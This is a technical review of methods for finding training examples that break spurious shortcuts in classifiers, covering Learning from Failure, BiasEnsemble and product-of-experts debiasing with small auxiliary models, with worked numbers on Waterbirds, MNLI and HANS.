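# Finding the training examples that break a shortcut from a model's own early mistakes

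## Shortcuts, groups and the problem of labelling examples without group labels

A classifier learns from labelled training examples, and it can learn to use any feature that helps predict the label, including features that have nothing to do with the task. A *shortcut* is an unrelated feature of this kind that predicts the right label in most of the training data and the wrong one in the rest. One network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers specific to each hospital, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe this case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and complain that the field has split into communities that use different terms (spurious correlation, simplicity bias, the Clever Hans effect) and mostly cite their own members.

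Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that makes the shortcut easy to see. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule that used only the background would get 4,555 of them right, or 95%, and the other 240 wrong.

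Each combination of a label and a value of the shortcut cue is a *group*, so Waterbirds has four. The 4,555 images in which the background matches the bird are *majority examples*, and the 240 in which it does not are *minority examples*. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, calling examples "bias-aligned" if the shortcut rule classifies them correctly and "bias-conflicting" if it does not. Whether an example is in the majority or the minority therefore depends on its label as well as the cue. For instance, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) notes that negation words such as "never" are typical of sentence pairs labelled "contradiction" and untypical of pairs labelled "entailment", so a pair containing "never" is a majority example under the first label and a minority example under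 the second.

The ordinary way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Here ℓ measures how badly the prediction for input x_i fits its label y_i. Every example counts equally, so the minority images carry a twentieth of the weight. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, this way. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet the network classified every training image correctly, including the 240 minority images, so it had fitted those images without learning to classify new ones like them.

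*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) uses the true group label of every training example to minimise the average loss of the group where that average is highest. Sagawa and colleagues combined it with strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly, and reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for a tuned ERM model. Researchers use group DRO as a benchmark for methods that work without group labels.

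Most practitioners have to work without group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that labelling groups in a collection of online comments would require someone to mark every demographic identity each comment mentions. That person would also have to know in advance what the shortcut is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that people may annotate the wrong thing, since the features a network relies on vary with its architecture and even its random starting weights.

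### The other datasets

Waterbirds is small and artificial. The other datasets that recur in this research are larger, and most of them consist of text.

- CelebA holds 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender as the shortcut. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men. The cue is lopsided: by the counts of LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, 98% of the men are not blond, but neither are 76% of the women.
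- MultiNLI, or MNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are a shortcut to "contradiction", and Sagawa and colleagues use them to define six groups.
- HANS is a test set for models trained on MNLI, and it targets a different shortcut, the assumption that a sentence entails any other sentence made of the same words. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this assumption and 261 that contradict it. Where it fails, the four models they tested mostly scored below 10%, with chance at 50%.
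- CivilComments consists of online comments with the labels toxic and non-toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. Some papers score it on four groups and others on sixteen overlapping ones, so their figures are not comparable.
- FEVER pairs a claim with a piece of evidence, and the task is to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
- QQP consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to spot duplicates. Korakakis and colleagues' ERM model scored 90.2% on ordinary QQP pairs and 33.8% on a test set where the usual cues mislead.

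### Identify, then change the training

Most methods that correct for shortcuts without group labels have two steps. First, an *identifier*, which is a model plus a rule for interpreting it, sorts the training set into presumed minority and presumed majority examples. The second step gives the presumed minority examples more influence on the training of the *learner*, the model that people will use.

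The simplest change is *upweighting*. Liu and colleagues take the *error set* E, the training examples that their identifier misclassifies, and multiply the loss on those examples by a factor λ:

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

In practice, they include λ copies of each example in E in every pass through the data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead resamples the training images so that each presumed group appears equally often. Korakakis and colleagues keep the example weights unchanged and blend the network's internal representation of a majority example with that of a minority example that has the same label. This dilutes the shortcut while the label stays correct.

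All of these depend on the earlier sorting. Designing an identifier means choosing which signal to use, when to read it and which model to read it from.

The easiest signal to compute is whether the model's prediction is right or wrong. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) still uses it, to route each example to an "easy" or a "hard" branch of a tree-shaped network. Loss is a graded version of the same signal that separates a confident mistake from a near miss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) scores each example by summing its losses over the epochs (passes through the training data). Other methods look for clusters, assuming that majority and minority examples of one class produce visibly different outputs or internal representations. Another signal is disagreement between two models.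 LaBonte and colleagues select the examples on which a briefly trained network and a fully trained one differ most, which they can do before they know the correct labels.

A large network eventually fits every training example, so a method that relies on its mistakes must record them before then. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained ResNet-50 made no mistakes on the Waterbirds training images, so its error set would have been empty. The point in training at which the mistakes are recorded is called the *stopping epoch*. Researchers usually choose it with a *group-labelled validation set*, a smaller held-out collection in which the group of each example is known. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity*, and Kumar both object that this brings back, on a smaller scale, the labels that the method was supposed to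 make unnecessary.

That leaves the model. Papers often speak of a separate *auxiliary model*, trained only to help train the learner, but "separate" covers a range.

Korakakis and colleagues use a weaker model of another kind, the very small language model TinyBERT, to find minority examples for the larger BERT-base, reasoning that a model with too few parameters relies more on shortcuts. Such a model may never fit the minority examples, so the epoch at which its training stops matters less. However, the two models may rely on different shortcuts.

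The mistakes can also come from a separate model with the learner's own architecture. Liu and colleagues train this copy for a limited number of epochs, collect its mistakes and then train the final model from scratch. A copy seems more likely to share the learner's shortcut, but this approach requires another training run and choosing the right epoch to stop at.

A method can also skip the second model and use the mistakes the learner itself makes partway through training. Korakakis and colleagues tried this too, using the examples BERT-base got wrong after two epochs. This approach takes the least compute, but it assumes that a learner that has just picked up the shortcut can expose it clearly enough to help correct itself.

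### From early mistakes to minority examples

If the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, the network learns it first, and for a while its predictions follow it. The shortcut gives the wrong label only on minority examples, so the network's early mistakes should mostly be on those examples.

Nam and colleagues found that the loss on majority examples dropped quickly towards zero, while the loss on minority examples first rose and fell only later. This gap nearly disappeared when the cue was harder to learn than the task itself. Yang and colleagues have since proved that a version of this early separation occurs in simple two-layer networks.

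Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds support the argument and also show its weak point. When they stopped ERM early, the network got only 7.1% of its worst training group right, as the argument predicts. But its accuracy over the whole training set was 86.2%, which means about 660 mistakes, and Waterbirds has only 240 minority images. At least 420 of the mistakes, nearly two thirds, must have fallen on images whose background pointed to the right answer. Sagawa and colleagues did not choose that stopping point in order to find minority examples, and a better choice would probably give a cleaner set. Still, "misclassified early" and "breaks the shortcut" are two different properties, and all four combinations can occur:

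| | Breaks the shortcut | Follows the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Misclassified early** | A waterbird on land that the network labels a landbird | A waterbird on water that the network labels a landbird, or a landbird on land that the dataset wrongly lists as a waterbird |
| **Classified correctly early** | A landbird on water that the network labels a landbird all the same | A landbird on land that the network labels a landbird |

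Images end up in the top right cell for at least two reasons. One is label imbalance. Only 23% of the training images are waterbirds, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why waterbirds on water appeared in their error set at 2.4 times their rate in the training data, even though the background points to the correct label. A bias towards the more common label would also put images in the bottom left cell, because it helps a network get landbirds on water right merely because landbirds are more common, and the identifier then misses those images.

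The other reason is wrong labels, which Waterbirds is known to contain. An error-based rule cannot distinguish a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" from a real waterbird on land. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, consider this the main weakness of methods that rely on high loss, and Li and colleagues make the same criticism about examples that are merely difficult.

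The premise looks doubtful on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy there fell as training went on. An early model therefore does better on the worst group than the finished one, so its mistakes are a poor guide to the finished model's failures.

An identifier's *recall* is the share of minority examples that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged examples that belong to the minority. Kumar's identifier flags an image if blurring it changes a fully trained network's prediction. On Waterbirds, it flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 minority images, so its recall was 70.4% (169/240) and its precision was 36.6% (169/462). Both measures require the true group labels, so researchers can compute them on a benchmark but not on the data without group labels that the method is meant for.

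Many identifiers have much lower precision than recall, and how much this hurts depends on what the false alarms are. Kumar argues from one dataset and a single training run that recall matters more, because giving extra weight to an ordinary majority image does little harm, whereas a missed minority image stays outnumbered. Yang and colleagues also worry about low recall, because if the identifier finds only a few minority examples, training has to weight them very heavily, which strengthens any weaker shortcut they share. Neither argument applies to false alarms with wrong labels. Extra weight on a mislabelled image trains the learner towards the wrong answer, so in a dataset with many such images, low precision could do much more harm than it did in Kumar's experiment.

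## Learning from Failure: a second network trained to rely on the shortcut

Training a model to use a shortcut is one way to make its mistakes expose that shortcut. Nam and colleagues did this in 2020 with Learning from Failure, which trains two networks with the same architecture side by side. The first is an auxiliary "biased network", whose training pushes it towards the shortcut. The second is the learner, which trains mostly on the examples that the biased network gets wrong. Researchers still use the method for comparison, as in *EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition.

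### Which cues do harm

The biased network is useful only if it learns the shortcut and not the task, so Nam and colleagues first examined when this happens. They used two datasets in which each image has two attributes, either of which can serve as the label. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit has a usual colour. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, each kind with a usual corruption, such as fog or pixelation. The attributes had their usual pairing in 99% of the training images. In the test set, every combination was equally common, so neither attribute predicted the other.

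A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on the balanced test, compared with 96.4% for a network whose training data had no correlation between digit and colour. But a network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the digit did not mislead it. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation likewise cut accuracy at naming the object from 80.0% to 22.7% but barely changed accuracy at naming the corruption. The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference. Nam and colleagues concluded that a cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the real feature.

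This is a little circular, because the main evidence that colour is easier is that networks prefer it. *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the field still lacks a theoretical definition of ease of learning. Nam and colleagues varied the ease of the cue directly, by making the corruptions more severe and so easier to detect. As they did, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks at naming the object fell from 35.4% to 22.7%. But severe corruption also makes the object harder to see, so the experiment does not show which change caused the drop.

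### A loss that plays down hard examples

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss is largest on examples the network gets badly wrong, so ordinary training works hard to fit them, including the minority examples. The biased network needs the opposite. Nam and colleagues took a loss from Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, who had designed it for data with wrong labels:

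$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As q approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Its gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=-p^{q-1}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}=p^{q}\left(-\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right)=p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

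The term in brackets is the gradient of −log p, so each example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. p^q is close to 1 when the network is confident and right, and close to 0 when it is confident and wrong.

It helps to put numbers on this. In a standard classifier, cross-entropy pushes up the score (logit) of the correct label with a strength of 1 − p, so the generalised loss does so with a strength of p^q(1 − p). Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7, which gives:

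| Probability given to the correct label | Push under cross-entropy | Factor p^0.7 | Push under generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

An example with p = 0.01 has twice as much influence as one with p = 0.5 under cross-entropy, but about an eighth as much under the generalised loss. Examples the network already classifies confidently have little influence under either loss, so the generalised loss favours them only relative to cross-entropy.

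The effect reinforces itself. As the network learns to predict the digit from the colour, p falls on the minority examples, and they lose most of their influence. Zhang and Sabuncu wanted networks to ignore wrong labels, but a network that relies on colour cannot distinguish a digit in an unusual colour from a digit with a wrong label.

### The relative difficulty weight and the training loop

The learner trains on ordinary cross-entropy, but the method multiplies each example's loss by a weight that Nam and colleagues call the relative difficulty score:

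$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)+\mathrm{CE}_{\text{learner}}(x)}$$

Two Waterbirds images, with made-up probabilities, show how the weight is calculated. The first is a majority example, a waterbird on water. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the learner gives it 0.80. The losses are 0.010 and 0.223, so the weight is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.223), or 0.04. The second is a minority example, a waterbird on land. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.50, the losses are 3.91 and 0.69, and the weight is 3.91/(3.91 + 0.69), or 0.85.

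The minority image therefore counts about twenty times as much. If every minority and majority image in the Waterbirds training set had the corresponding weight, the 240 minority images would have a total weight of 204 and the 4,555 majority images a total of 196. The totals would be nearly equal without anyone choosing an upweighting factor.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples from the full training set.
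2. Update the biased network on the batch with generalised cross-entropy.
3. Compute each example's weight from the two networks' losses, and update the learner with the weighted cross-entropy.

At first the two networks have similar losses, so the weights are near 0.5. The weights spread out as the biased network learns the shortcut. Every example has a graded weight, so there is no error set. There is also no stopping epoch for the biased network, because the generalised loss is supposed to stop it from fitting the minority examples at all. Only the learner is needed after training.

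### The 2020 results

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Nam and colleagues reported in 2020. Except on BAR, each is an average that counts every combination of label and cue equally. BAR is a set of photographs of six actions that Nam and colleagues put together. They trained on images showing each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested on images showing it elsewhere.

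| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO (uses group labels) | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 95% majority examples | 77.6 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| Colored MNIST, 99.5% | 35.3 | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% | 45.2 | 53.2 | 60.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% | 17.9 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 70.3 | 85.4 | 84.2 |
| CelebA, heavy make-up | 62.0 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| BAR | 51.9 | – | 63.0 |

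Learning from Failure often beat group DRO on the averages in this table, but group DRO targets the worst group. On CelebA's minority test images, group DRO did better for both labels. BAR's training set was meant to contain no minority examples, so the 11-point gain there is unlikely to come from finding them. Nam and colleagues attribute it to the extra weight on relatively hard images.

Learning from Failure's most informative experiment replaced the generalised loss in the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy and changed nothing else. On Colored MNIST with 99% majority examples, the learner's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, which is no better than ERM. An ordinary network gets about half of the minority test digits right, so it has partly learned the task, and its losses don't separate majority from minority examples well. The biased network trained with the generalised loss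 did little better than random guessing on those digits.

How the learner uses the biased network also matters. When Nam and colleagues used the biased network to mask the learner's predictions instead of weighting examples, accuracy in the same setting was only 52.4%. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the biased network to adjust the learner's output scores during training. This raised minority accuracy from 62.2% to 66.5% on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs labeled young or old, with gender as the shortcut.

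### BiasEnsemble: cleaning the biased network's training data

The generalised loss reduces the influence of minority examples but does not remove it. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) compared the usual biased network with one trained on the true shortcut labels. The usual network did better on balanced test data, which is a fault in a biased network because it means the network has learned some of the real task. It also produced a smaller difference in weight between minority and majority examples, and the learner trained with those weights was less accurate.

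They then used the true group labels to remove examples from the biased network's training data, while the learner kept the full set. Minority examples made up 1% of each dataset, and the biased network trained on ordinary cross-entropy. In Dogs & Cats, the shortcut is the colour of the animal's fur. The figures are the learner's accuracy on the test sets:

| Data left for the biased network | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
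|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58.5 | 62.1 | 53.1 |
| All majority, 60% of minority examples | 73.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| All majority, 20% of minority examples | 81.6 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 20% of majority, 20% of minority examples | 63.2 | 69.1 | 60.8 |

On Dogs & Cats, withholding 64 of about 8,100 images from the biased network raised the learner's accuracy by 26 points. The learner's own data and training procedure stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the quality of the identifier matters. The last row shows that the biased network also needs many majority examples to learn the shortcut.

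In practice nobody has the group labels for this, so Lee and colleagues built a filter called BiasEnsemble. They use the generalised loss to train five networks from different random starting weights, for 1,000 iterations each, compared with 50,000 for the main training. Each network votes to keep a training example if it gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.99. Examples with three or more votes form the biased network's training set. The biased network still computes a loss for every example, including the discarded ones, because the learner's example weights depend on that loss.

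The method uses five networks because a shortcut such as gender consists of several visual cues. Heat maps of the image regions each network used showed that one relied mainly on the lips and another on the hair. On Dogs & Cats, accuracy was 77.0% with a single network as the filter and 81.5% with five, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 6.6 points to 1.1.

Lee and colleagues added the filter to Learning from Failure and to a related method from *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021), known as DisEnt. DisEnt also trains a biased network, and it creates extra minority examples by swapping the part of the internal representation that carries the cue between images. With 1% minority examples in training, test accuracy changed as follows:

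| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | with BiasEnsemble | DisEnt | with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.1 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| BFFHQ | 61.0 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 73.5 |
| Dogs & Cats | 48.1 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 65.7 | 80.7 |
| BAR | 70.6 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 73.3 |

The gains shrink when minority examples are more common. At 5%, the filter added only 0.4 points to Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST. Some of the improvement comes from longer training, because the filter takes 5,000 extra iterations. When Lee and colleagues gave plain Learning from Failure the same extra iterations, its accuracy rose by 3.3 points on Dogs & Cats, about a third of the filter's gain, and by 1.7 points on BAR, about half of the filter's gain. They also report the best test accuracy reached during each run, which inflates every method's result but probably affects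 the comparison between methods less.

On BFFHQ, the filter discarded about 76% of the minority images (roughly 145 of 192) and about 8% of the 19,008 majority images, so its recall was good but its precision was only about 9%. The low precision did little harm because a wrongly discarded majority image is only removed from the biased network's training set. The network can still classify that image correctly from the shortcut, and the learner then gives it a low weight. A stricter version left just 2% of the minority images but discarded more than 40% of the majority images, and the learner's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.0%.

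In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) train the biased network only on generated images, using 1,000 per class. The images come from a generator trained on the biased dataset, which tends to reproduce the typical combinations. With the same relative difficulty weight, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6%, compared with 78.0% for the original method. The comparison is loose, because the lower figure comes from earlier work and the biased network in *Diffusing DeBias* also had a different architecture and pretraining. The generator is also slow to train, taking about 14 hours on BFFHQ.

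### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to a second network is that it roughly doubles the memory needed for training, although it adds no overhead once the learner is in use. Lee and colleagues reply that BiasEnsemble increases the number of training iterations by only a tenth, and that the five filter networks can use the same memory one at a time.

Tuning is a more serious concern, because choosing settings well may require a group-labelled validation set. Nam and colleagues say that their weight has no setting to tune and that they took q = 0.7 from Zhang and Sabuncu. Lee and colleagues used the same filter settings on every dataset, and thresholds from 0.9 to 0.999 all improved on plain Learning from Failure. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues used q = 0.8 on Waterbirds and 0.7 elsewhere. Ciranni and colleagues also say that biased networks fit minority examples within a few epochs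 unless carefully tuned.

The biased network trains independently of the learner, but the weights on the learner's training examples depend on both networks. In the Waterbirds example, the majority image had a weight of 0.04. If the learner improves until it gives that image's label a probability of 0.99, as the biased network does, the two losses are equal and the weight rises to 0.5.

Nam and colleagues compute the weights from a moving average of each example's loss to keep training stable. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that the method also rescales the losses within each class, and they propose a simpler weight, (1 − p)^q, where p is the probability the biased network gives to the correct label. With q = 0.7, the two Waterbirds images would have weights of 0.04 and 0.99 regardless of the learner's predictions. In their system, this weight gave higher accuracy than the relative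 difficulty weight in 11 of 12 settings, and results usually varied less between runs.

Neither weight solves the problem of wrong labels. The generalised loss keeps the biased network from fitting mislabelled images, which made it useful to Zhang and Sabuncu. Here, though, their loss therefore stays high, and both formulas give these images a large weight in the learner's training.

Learning from Failure can also hurt performance when the shortcut is weak or absent. On Colored MNIST with 20% minority examples, Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured 94.9% for ordinary training and 70.2% for Learning from Failure. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap on data with no shortcut, where ordinary training scored 94.1% and Learning from Failure scored 70.2%. Adding BiasEnsemble raised Learning from Failure's score only to 84.1%.

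Kuang and colleagues argue that real datasets are often closer to this case than to the benchmarks. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, a person being male is a cue for a skateboard, but by their measure only 8% of the images carry a strongly predictive cue. The rest are neither majority nor minority examples. The biased network has no shortcut to use on them, so it learns the real task from them. Its loss on them falls, so the learner gives little weight to the examples that would teach it the most.

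Nam and colleagues had argued that a user needs to know only whether the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, but a user who does not know whether the data contains a shortcut cannot answer that. Kuang and colleagues suggest destroying the real feature in the biased network's training images, for example by cutting each image into patches and shuffling them so that shapes disappear while colours and textures remain. On the data without a shortcut, this raised Learning from Failure from 70.2% to 93.2%, close to ordinary training. The user must know which feature the task depends on, however, and shuffling patches would not help if the shortcut were itself a shape.

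## Small language models as shortcut detectors

Researchers in language inference also began by building each auxiliary model around a shortcut they had already found. In 2020 two groups showed that an auxiliary model could find shortcuts without researchers knowing them in advance if it was too weak to learn the task.

Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and use BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, as the learner. The results are dated, but Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* that large language models can still exploit shortcuts. Without changing the trained model, their method averages its predictions over copies of the input edited to give the shortcut a different value.

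### Auxiliary models for a known shortcut

In an inference pair, the first sentence is the *premise* and the second is the *hypothesis*. The correct label should depend on both. But *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple text classifier could predict the label well from the hypothesis alone, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) used the same kind of classifier as a baseline. This worked because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Many wrote contradictions by just negating the premise, which tied words like "not" to the contradiction label.

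A classifier that isn't given the premise can't do natural language inference, so its correct answers point to shortcuts. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) used such a classifier as an auxiliary model, along with two others. One was given the words of both sentences but not their order, and the other used handcrafted features such as word overlap and negation. On MNLI, the three models scored 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label.

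All three auxiliaries helped BERT-base on HANS, a test set in which every hypothesis reuses words from the premise. He et al. measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on the pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Averaged over HANS's three types of word overlap, F1 rose from 7 with ordinary training to 58 with the handcrafted auxiliary and 48 with each of the other two. The hypothesis-only model cannot detect word overlap, so its gain must have come from something else, perhaps making the learner less likely to predict entailment. A better HANS score is therefore weak evidence that an auxiliary has found the shortcut HANS tests.

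### Product of experts

He and colleagues trained the learner with a *product of experts*, as did Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. Let b be the auxiliary model's probabilities for the classes and p the learner's. The method adds their logarithms and renormalises:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\log b),\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j},\qquad L=-\log\hat p_y$$

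Here y is the correct label. Training changes only the learner, and the learner makes predictions alone at test time.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with an assumption: once the label is known, the shortcut features x_s and the rest of the input x_r are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x_r)\,\frac{P(y\mid x_s)}{P(y)}$$

The auxiliary supplies P(y | x_s), and if the classes are equally common, P(y) is constant and can be ignored. For the product to be correct, the learner must supply P(y | x_r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut.

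The assumption failed in one synthetic test, where Clark and colleagues added a second feature that revealed when the shortcut was unreliable. Training led the learner to cancel out the auxiliary's prediction in those cases, and it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class the shortcut indicated, instead of the correct 33%.

Under ordinary cross-entropy, the push on the learner's score for the correct label is 1 − p_y. With the combined probabilities, it becomes 1 − p̂_y. Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and the auxiliary gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two classes 0.05 each. Early in training, the learner gives contradiction 0.40 and neutral and entailment 0.30 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each class gives 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015. Dividing these by their sum, 0.39, gives combined probabilities of about 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04.

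| Case | Learner's probability for the correct label | Auxiliary's | Combined | Push under cross-entropy | Push under the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority example: the label is contradiction | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Minority example: the label is entailment | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| The same minority example, once the learner gets it right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
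| The label is contradiction, but the auxiliary is undecided | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On the majority example, the auxiliary already makes the combined prediction nearly correct, so the learner has little left to improve. If the auxiliary's confidence rises to 0.99, the push on the learner drops below 0.01.

The third row shows how the product differs from upweighting. Multiplying the loss by 1 − b_y, a common weighting, would leave a push of about 0.10 here, while the product gives 0.51 because the learner has to become confident enough to outweigh the auxiliary's mistake. Some papers use the name "product of experts" more loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model, but only to give less weight in the loss to examples on which that model is confident.

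### Weakness from too few parameters

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, kept the product of experts but replaced the purpose-built auxiliary model with TinyBERT, which has two layers and about 4 million parameters. They trained it on the same MNLI data as the learner, with ordinary cross-entropy and no information about shortcuts.

Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence to see what it had learned. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of those the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. Researchers had already found both shortcuts by hand. The check could not rule out others, and Sanh and colleagues noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to make the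 model predict contradiction.

Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, which the overlap shortcut gets right, and half are not. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT-base, product with TinyBERT | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| BERT-base, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
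| BERT-base, product with Clark and colleagues' word-overlap model | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 |

TinyBERT more than doubled the learner's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs but lowered it by 17 points on the entailment pairs. Over both halves, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, about the same as the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues reached with an auxiliary designed specifically for this shortcut.

The results on other shortcuts were less impressive. On MNLI's "hard" test set, which consists of pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, the product scored 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary training. On a FEVER test set designed to defeat models that read only the claim, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, but an earlier system with an auxiliary model built for that shortcut had reached 66.3%.

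Sanh and colleagues then tried auxiliary models with up to 41.4 million parameters. With larger auxiliaries, the learner's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs rose, while its MNLI accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply. With the largest auxiliary, the learner got 97% of the non-entailment pairs right but only 3% of the entailment pairs, which averages to chance. Its MNLI accuracy was 28%, worse than guessing among three classes.

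The worked example suggests why. A stronger auxiliary is right and confident on more examples, partly because it has learned some of the real task, and the learner gets almost no gradient from those examples. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the auxiliary's mistakes, which train the learner to contradict it. Lee and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with images. The collapse is visible in ordinary validation accuracy, so avoiding it does not require group labels.

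### Weakness from too little data

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used an auxiliary with the same architecture as the learner but weakened it by training it on less data. For MNLI, they trained a copy of BERT-base for three epochs on 2,000 random examples out of about 392,000, then used it to make predictions on the rest of the training set.

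The idea came from an experiment with an artificial shortcut. Utama and colleagues added a number to 30% of the MNLI hypotheses, usually one that matched the label. Early in training, BERT-base got almost 100% of test examples right when the number matched the label and almost none when it did not.

Utama and colleagues considered using an early checkpoint of the learner as the auxiliary, which would avoid training a second model, but rejected it because its confidence was too low. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most predictions had a probability of around 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a uniform guess. In a product of experts, an auxiliary like that changes almost nothing, as the last row of the worked example shows. Training for several epochs on a smaller sample produced a model that relied on the shortcut and was also confident. The objection to early checkpoints doesn't apply to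 methods that use only whether each prediction is right or wrong, because they ignore the probabilities.

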